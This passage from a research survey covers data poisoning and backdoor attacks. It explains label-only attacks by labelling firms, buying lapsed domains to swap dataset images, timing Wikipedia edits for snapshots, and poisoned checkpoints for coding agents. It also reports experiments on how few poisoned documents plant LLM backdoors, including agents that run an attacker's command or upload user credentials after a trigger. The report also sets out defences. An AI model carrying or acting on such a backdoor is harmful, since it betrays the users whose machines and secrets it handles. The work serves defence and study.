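Of 1,200 intended omissions, fewer than two would succeed. Adding a false truck label would be easier at first, because 83% of the pictures would have at least one colluder among their eight workers. But other workers then had to mark and outline every object, and they could report that there was no truck.

As with single labels, the main danger is therefore a firm that supplies every answer. A developer could send the same pictures to a second, independent firm and accept any category that either firm marks. If the attacker left out an object, it would still be labeled as long as the second firm noticed it. This need not be expensive. Finding the categories in all 328,000 MS-COCO pictures took about 20,000 hours of work, or 27 seconds each time a worker checked a picture. At that pace, having one worker check each of 80,000 pictures would take about 600 hours.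 The firms must be independent, however, and they are not if both use the same subcontractor.

### Checks by another model

Software could do the second labelling more cheaply. One common method, confident learning, trains a model on the suspect labels and flags those that conflict with its predictions for items it has not trained on. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) adapts it to multi-label data by checking each category separately and combining the flags. The result depends on the model's accuracy, and a backdoor makes the model inaccurate on the items with false labels. If the model has learned to overlook traffic lights near people and cars, its predictions will match the false labels.

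Confident learning also misses many accidental errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 40,000 document pages with one label each. A manual review had found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful, and confident learning with its default settings caught less than a quarter of those.

A model that has never seen the suspect labels is much better at detecting false ones. Dey and Islam ran the same check twice on the CIFAR-10 pictures in which an attacker had relabelled dogs as cats. When the check used a model trained on the poisoned labels, it rated the false label as more suspicious than a correct one 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. With a public model, it did so 96.7% of the time. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, to separate clean from poisoned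 items and to guide retraining. This method cut the success rates of 11 types of attack, including those that change only labels, to below 1%.

Small objects in crowded scenes are probably harder to notice. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) used software to add more than 200,000 labels to MS-COCO for small objects that people had missed, without manual relabelling, and models trained on the new labels performed better. However, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that current tools for detecting label errors do well on artificial errors but struggle with real ones.

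### Counting combinations and testing each category

The attack leaves a trace that a developer could find without looking at any pictures. Because the attacker removes the label "traffic light" from every picture labelled with the whole trigger, no picture in the poisoned MS-COCO training set has all three of the labels "person", "car" and "traffic light", although about 1,200 should. On VOC, the labels "person" and "car" never occur together, which would be easy to notice because there are only 190 possible pairs of labels. If the attacker adds the label "truck" instead, every picture labelled with the trigger is also labelled "truck".

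Eighty categories form 82,160 possible triples, and a computer can count in seconds how often each one appears in the labels. Most rare triples are not signs of tampering, since few photographs contain combinations such as a giraffe, a toaster and a snowboard. A triple is suspicious if it never appears even though each pair within it is common. Chen, Lou and colleagues did not try this check. An attacker who expected it could leave the correct labels on some of the pictures, but those labels would teach the model the right answer and probably weaken the backdoor.

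Testing the finished model on particular combinations should work too, provided the attacker didn't supply the test labels. In a test set of 5,000 pictures, a combination found in 1.5% of pictures would appear about 75 times, and one found in 0.35% about 17 times. A poisoned ML-Decoder would miss the traffic light in about nine out of ten of those pictures, compared with about one out of ten for a clean model.

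Scoring each category separately would be enough to raise suspicion. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on VOC. Mean average precision fell by about 2 points, but average precision for the attacked category fell by about 20. Averaging hides such a drop, especially in a dataset with many categories. A loss of 20 points in one of MS-COCO's 80 categories lowers the mean by only a quarter of a point.

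### Newer attacks

Xu and colleagues also designed a label-only attack that avoids this drop. Its trigger is a visual feature unrelated to the categories, such as background colour, rather than a combination of objects. A neural network finds this feature in the existing pictures. The attacked category kept an average precision of about 93 on both VOC datasets. However, the attack succeeded only 67.5% and 70.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% and 85.2% for the older attack in the same tests. The attacker must also run each input through a neural network to add the trigger.

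The new attack also requires less access to the training data, at least on single-label data. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 90.3% of the time when the attacker could see only a tenth of the training set. Dividing the labeling among several firms may therefore not be enough, and someone still has to label the same pictures twice. Confident learning did not isolate the false labels, though a later version of the paper cautions that this result applies only to the models, data and settings tested. It recommends having several parties label and audit the data.

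Huang and Wong use "multi-label" in a different sense in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2025). Each picture in their datasets has one label, and "multi-label" means that the attacker can choose any wrong answer when using the backdoor. The attacker trains a clean model, uses it to calculate faint changes that push pictures towards a chosen class, and puts the changed pictures into the training set. This gives the attacker more control than a fixed combination of objects does, but the attacker must know the victim's type of model and be allowed to alter pictures. A labelling firm would have trouble using this attack, because a developer who kept the original files could find every altered picture by comparing the two versions.

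## Data taken from the web, shared datasets and other models

Most of the text used to train language models, and most of the captioned pictures used to train image models, come from people who, unlike a labelling firm under contract, have never dealt with the developer and may not know that anyone uses their work. An attacker can alter this data by controlling one step between its publication and its use in training, and sometimes less than an hour of control is enough.

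### Who can change the data along the way

1. *Publication.* The owner of a website can change it at any time, and almost any visitor can change a wiki. Some owners already write for machines. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives the web, examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models to read. A few contained prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them.

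2. *Collection.* A crawler, a program that follows links, copies pages into an archive. Whoever runs the crawler or hosts a copy of the archive could alter the pages. Common Crawl's monthly archive, for example, also has a mirror on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets and models.

3. *Packaging.* Maintainers select items, attach captions or labels, and publish a dataset. Some publish the files themselves. Others publish only a list of web addresses, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright.

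4. *Download.* A listed address delivers whatever its current owner has put there. If the dataset consists of files, the uploader can replace them, and so can anyone who breaks into the uploader's account.

5. *Generation.* Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Whoever trained or poisoned the writing model can influence that text, possibly through signals that no reader would notice.

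The owner of a web page can also affect training data written by models. AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as browsing, often learn from recordings of another agent at work. If the recorded agent visits a page with hidden instructions and follows them, its misbehaviour becomes a training example. *Malice in Agentland* calls this environment poisoning and distinguishes it from poisoned training data and from base models that already contain a backdoor.

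### Why nobody reads it all

Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a one-month archive of 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, or about 355 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The August archive had 2.14 billion pages. A person checking one page a minute would get through about 10,000 in a working month, so keeping up with the crawls would take about 214,000 people. Image datasets are also too large to check by hand. LAION-5B lists five billion captioned images, which would fill several hundred terabytes, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023).

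Random checks would not help much. If an attacker had planted 1,000 pages in the August archive, a sample of a million pages would have only a 37% chance of containing any of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The developer can't always rely on a page's history, because 479 million of the addresses in the June archive, nearly a quarter, had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

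### Web addresses that change hands

If a dataset lists the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures, a later downloader may see different pictures from the ones the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning". The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because people rent domain names, and when someone stops paying for one, anybody can take it over and serve new pictures at every address under it. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the published list.

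In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets. They calculated how many pictures an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on lapsed domains, starting with the cheapest per picture. The table gives their figures for six datasets. The last two columns are minimum estimates.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On lapsed domains | Share $1,000 could buy | Pictures $1,000 could buy |
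|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The same budget generally buys a larger share of an old dataset, because more of its domains have lapsed. It still buys far more pictures in the newer datasets because they are much larger. At July 2023 domain prices, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Even a new dataset is exposed, because domains can lapse while it is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of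 it.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

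An attacker who can change the pictures but not their captions can still change a model. For example, the attacker can make a model mistake a certain photograph for an apple by placing it at web addresses whose captions mention apples. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures for each of ten target labels, and the attack worked for six labels.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had actually poisoned a dataset by buying expired domains. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers found only one domain with more than ten pictures where both the owner and the pictures had changed. It belonged to a speculator and returned an advertisement for every picture. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, and none of the domains they inspected looked malicious. This is fairly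 good evidence that nobody had mounted a large attack on these two datasets. It is weaker evidence about small attacks, because the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed picture.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Developers who want Wikipedia's text usually download a snapshot, because the live site forbids crawlers. If a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if editors undo it on the live site within minutes, as they do with most vandalism. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

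At the time of their study, the English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article $i$ from the start time $t_0$ and the times of the previous snapshot:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Most predictions were right to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues compared them with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors undid changes, and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the snapshot. An attacker who edited 20 articles would then have a 74% chance of getting at least one edit in, if the outcomes were independent. The attacker could also try again at the next snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison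 than the English one. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

Carlini and colleagues estimated these figures from records because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They expect that edit limits and blocks on suspicious accounts would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. Poisoning a few articles would be a more realistic aim for an attacker. How much that matters depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, an influential early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a larger and more varied dataset. Datasets in other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily.

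The remedy is to make the attack work only if the malicious edit survives for longer. If the program visited articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours, the average, would have only about a 10% chance of being captured. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and then apply corrections from trusted editors. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so even an attacker with perfect timing would succeed much less often.

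Both remedies work less well on articles that few people watch, and an attacker with many accounts can keep restoring an edit. The records cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. A false statement that no editor recognises as false will survive any delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 version of the study reports no change to how Wikimedia makes snapshots.

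### Datasets and models for coding agents

Companies rarely train a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on a user's computer) from scratch. They usually take a checkpoint, the saved weights of somebody else's model, and train it further on a dataset that may come from a public host. In *Trained to betray* (Microsoft, November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. A coding agent with a backdoor can act on a wrong answer, often with its user's permissions, whereas an image classifier only gives one.

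*Thought-Transfer* (2026) shows that poisoned items need not resemble the attacker's target task. The researchers altered 200 of the 20,000 items in a public dataset for training models to reason about programming. None of the 200 was about extracting data from web pages. Yet when the trained model wrote a program for that purpose, it imported a package with a slightly wrong name 98% of the time. An attacker who had published malicious software under that name could get it onto the user's computer. A developer who checked only the training items about extracting data from web pages would have missed every altered item.

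Poisoned checkpoints are also easy to make. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five open models, with one small round of extra training for each. It also explains why an attacker might choose a concept as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. A concept trigger is harder to train, because the model must learn to combine many small cues, but it leaves developers no suspicious phrase to search for.

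The harmful models found on public sites have mostly contained malicious code in their files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security firm JFrog that found such code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners as the first line of defence against malicious code. These scanners are much less useful against a backdoor in the weights, because there is no malicious program to find.

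Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reported that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. Microsoft had not seen anyone use this technique outside the laboratory, according to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026). The backdoors in *Thought-Transfer* and in AISLE's five models were also laboratory demonstrations. They show what an attacker could do with a downloaded dataset or checkpoint, but not how often attackers do it.

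### What a hash proves

The standard protection against altered files is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula $H$ computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used formula. The maintainer records $h_i = H(x_i)$ when collecting picture $x_i$. Anyone who later downloads a picture $x_i'$ from the same address keeps it only if

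$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

The buyer of a lapsed domain can still serve a new picture, but the downloader will discard it.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. If the page's owner was the attacker all along, the poisoned picture has a valid hash, and the check ensures that everyone receives exactly that picture. A maintainer who adds hashes to an old dataset by downloading the pictures again may likewise record an attacker's replacements. Carlini and colleagues therefore supplied backup hashes for datasets whose original or nearly original files they still had.

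A hash also protects only the data it was computed from. The maintainers of LAION-5B released a version with hashes of each address and caption, which did not protect the pictures. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in shared collections of skills, add-ons that teach agents particular tasks. One malicious skill can spread to every agent that installs skills automatically, and checking the software's hashes cannot reveal what the skill will lead an agent to do.

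Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one per dataset could verify them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the same mistake in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, which researchers disclosed in September 2026. The agents used a hash to request a specific, reviewed version of a plugin, but never checked that the code they received was that version.

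By 2024, the maintainers of six datasets in the study had published SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. These datasets included Conceptual Captions 3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. Some of the conference's reviewers objected that the attack revealed no fundamental flaw, since it worked only where standard protection was missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

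Maintainers have a reason to leave out the hash check. Websites often shrink pictures, crop them or save them in a new format for ordinary reasons, and any of these changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available pictures, most of them presumably harmless, to keep out the few thousand that an attacker with $1,000 could have replaced. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

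A perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when a picture is resized or compressed, would save many of these pictures. COYO-700M uses one. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so this is a poor defence against deliberate poisoning. A maintainer with enough storage and the legal right to distribute the pictures can avoid the problem by publishing the actual files, so that downloaders don't depend on thousands of separate websites.

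### Signatures and provenance records

When a dataset or checkpoint comes as files, its publisher can sign the release with a secret key. The signature shows that the holder of the key released those exact files, so someone without the key cannot replace them on the hosting site and pass the replacements off as the originals. It does not show whether the publisher is honest or has kept the key safe. An attacker who stole the key in a break-in could use it to sign a poisoned dataset. Even large publishers can suffer break-ins. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the Miasma worm, a self-replicating attack tool, led to 73 of Microsoft's repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub being disabled in June 2026, after a developer opened a contaminated project folder.

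A provenance record lists where each item came from, when it was collected and who has handled it since. For model-generated text, it can also list the checkpoint that produced the text and the web pages that the model had processed. Such a record makes an attack easier to undo, though it doesn't prevent one. A developer who learns that a domain changed owners in March can remove everything collected from it since the change, and if a checkpoint turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can remove all the text it generated. The defence of Dawson and colleagues, which trains a separate model for each contributor, also depends on knowing who supplied each item. On the web, however, one attacker can own many domains and appear to be many contributors.

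Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of each dataset's web addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. These logs would prevent a dishonest maintainer from secretly giving one company a different version of the dataset.

None of this helps much with a general crawl, which has no trusted original to compare new pages with and no editors to undo malicious changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. That would also make a large crawl much less useful, since much specialised knowledge appears on only one or two pages. They leave the general problem open and consider any choice of trusted domains ad hoc at best.

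## How few poisoned examples are enough

A larger dataset protects against a poisoning attack that needs a fixed share of the training data, but not against one that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. It may even make the second kind of attack easier, because it draws on more websites where someone could plant those examples. Common Crawl's August archive, for instance, held 2.14 billion pages. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the archive would have to plant about 2.1 million pages, while one who needed only 250 pages would have to control about one in 8.6 million.

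Earlier research on language models usually measured poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Their models had between 600 million and 7 billion parameters, and all trained on 100 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. In most experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiments could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share.

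### Why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor

The share does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly follows a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$:

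$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

If the amount of poison stays fixed while the dataset grows, the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ falls, and so does the damage. With $a = 2$, the value that smooth mathematical models of training usually give, ten times as much data would cut the damage a hundredfold. In the actual training runs, $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Kearns and Li's limit is also a share of the data, because it concerns a learner's overall error, which a backdoor hardly changes.

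A backdoor also differs in that its trigger may appear only in the poisoned examples, so no clean example teaches the model the right response to it. A simplified calculation shows why the number could then be what counts. Suppose a dataset has $D$ examples, of which $N$ are poisoned, and each training step averages over a batch of $B$ examples. One pass through the data takes $D/B$ steps, and the average batch contains $BN/D$ poisoned examples. If each of these pushes the weights towards the backdoor by $\eta g/B$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the clean examples push neither way, the total push is

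$$\frac{D}{B}\cdot\frac{BN}{D}\cdot\frac{\eta g}{B} = \frac{\eta g N}{B}$$

The size of the dataset cancels out. In a real network, clean examples also change the weights that hold the backdoor, so only experiments can show how accurate this approximation is.

### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, some of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. Among these, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random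 and ran each configuration three times. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also began to work at a similar point in training at every size, after the model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

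Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the diluting effect of extra clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, so dilution had little effect over this fourfold range.

They then taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when they were packed into a few batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

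The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate, the share of triggered harmful requests with which the model complied, for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

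$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number hardly changes, though the poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit nearly as well, so this one is unreliable for datasets much larger than those they tested.

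The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German, increasing the step size 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The simplified calculation also predicts a drop, but a larger one.

### A harder behaviour needs more poison

Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with a more complicated backdoor, which was supposed to make it upload the user's credentials as well as carry out the user's request once the date given to it reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time.

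No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples here too, but this backdoor needed at least 25 times the roughly 30 that the Llama formula gives. The Llama backdoor only had to stop the model from refusing, while this one required the model to learn a new action and link it to an inconspicuous trigger. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so the difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

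Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 planted backdoors misfired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. An attacker who controls a small part of a large dataset doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the clean examples that keep the backdoor from misfiring.

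### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it a command-line agent, which carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. The first stage used example answers, the second used preferences between answers, and the third rewarded the model for completing tasks.

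The researchers tested two triggers. The first was a file path containing a certain company's name, which is ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The second was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. An attempt succeeded if the agent's output contained a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The table shows the results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs, with the range across runs in brackets.

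| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
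| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The largest model ran the command in about half of all attempts with the ordinary trigger and in fewer than one in 50 with the rare string. Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts, which reach nine in ten for the ordinary trigger, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Counting this way makes the attack look more reliable than it is.

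Repeated attempts also help less than one might expect, because some prompts are much more susceptible than others. If every prompt were equally susceptible to the rare string, 32 attempts on the largest model would succeed at least once on more than a third of prompts, but they did so on only 10.5%.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After the clean training, the models poisoned with the more effective of two document styles chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The clean models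 never produced it, with or without the trigger.

The poisoning rate alone does not determine the outcome. With the same share of poison and the same ordinary trigger, the figure for the largest model was 92.7% with one style of document and only 3.2% with the other. An attacker who can poison enough of the data may still fail by writing the wrong kind of text.

### Fixed numbers and fixed datasets

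Two studies tested poisoning in pretraining. Souly and colleagues increased the size of the models and their datasets together while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, and the attack succeeded about as often. Hu and colleagues enlarged only the models, keeping the dataset and the poison fixed, and the attack succeeded more often. These results are compatible if larger models learn more from the same poison and the extra clean text that usually goes with a larger model slightly weakens the poison's effect.

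Other evidence supports the first half of that explanation. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models generally learn harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones, although Google's Gemma-2 models probably show the opposite trend. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model was also trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25, so size may not be the only reason for the difference between them.

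The studies' results differ more sharply at 250 poisoned documents. That number reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish, but Hu and colleagues found that it never succeeded at any of their three model sizes. The difference is partly due to document length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues used.

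A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of the shorter documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is 0.0005% of the dataset. With this much poison and the rare string as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of all attempts. It never produced the command without the trigger. The backdoor survived, but it was far weaker than the gibberish backdoor that a similar amount of poison created. Running a specific command is harder to learn than writing gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after further clean training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs at the end of pretraining.

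The result at 0.0005% comes from a single training run. In another single run, with 20 times as many poisoned documents, the attack succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts, which suggests that chance has a large effect at these poisoning levels.

Hu and colleagues also ran a small test in which they kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training data grew with the model. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These were single runs too, and they show no clear trend. There is therefore strong evidence that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough for simple behaviours, but none yet for backdoors that make an agent act.

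### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a language model further, usually on data that they control much more closely. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, this did almost nothing against the ordinary trigger. Clean training in fact made the backdoor usable, because it taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. The figure for 32 attempts on the largest model was only 30.2% just after pretraining, but 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

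Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that whether an attack survives clean training depends on the behaviour it teaches. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean training on example answers and preferences. These made models write gibberish, reveal their private instructions, or favour a certain product or false claim. The fourth, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack survived even at a rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

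Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives such training. In their other experiments, clean training always weakened the backdoor, but at very different speeds. The switch to German faded slowly as pretraining continued on clean text. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training against the behaviour itself worked fastest. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the switch to German, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

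A developer who does not know what the attacker planted cannot write such examples on purpose. Safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack failed. But nothing in ordinary training teaches a model not to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

Clean training on similar tasks can also weaken a backdoor, even when that isn't its purpose. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with programming agents that had a backdoor that made them upload secret credentials. Fine-tuning on clean programming tasks cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, then left the rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%.

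Yet the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived well, even though command-line and programming examples made up half of the main dataset in their first stage of clean training. The reason for the difference is unclear. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor during pretraining, while Zhan and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning, and the triggers and models also differed. Clean training is worth doing, but a developer cannot assume that it has removed a backdoor.

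### Easy and hard targets

The amount of poison a targeted attack needs depends heavily on which input the attacker chooses. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make image classifiers misread 100 test pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes in turn. For each of the 900 combinations, they faintly altered 500 training pictures (1% of the total) and left the labels correct. They assumed that the attacker knew the training data, network type and training method.

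They trained eight networks for each combination and counted a success only if the network gave the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked on all eight networks in 58.7% of the combinations, and less than 40% of the time in 17.4% of them.

Pictures that are easy for models trained on clean data to classify are generally hard targets for poisoning attacks. Researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each test picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the aeroplane pictures classified correctly most often, and 93.8% of the time on those classified correctly least often. This measure did not reliably predict attack success on a dataset with 200 classes and fewer pictures of each.

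More poison only partly made up for a hard target. In a test with ten easy and ten hard target pictures, 50 poisoned training pictures gave a 70% success rate on the easy ones. On the hard ones, 2,500 gave 72.5%, and no amount tested raised the rate above 77.5%. An attacker who would accept any of several mistakes can therefore succeed with very little poison, while one who needs a particular mistake may fail even with a lot.

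### From these experiments to the largest models

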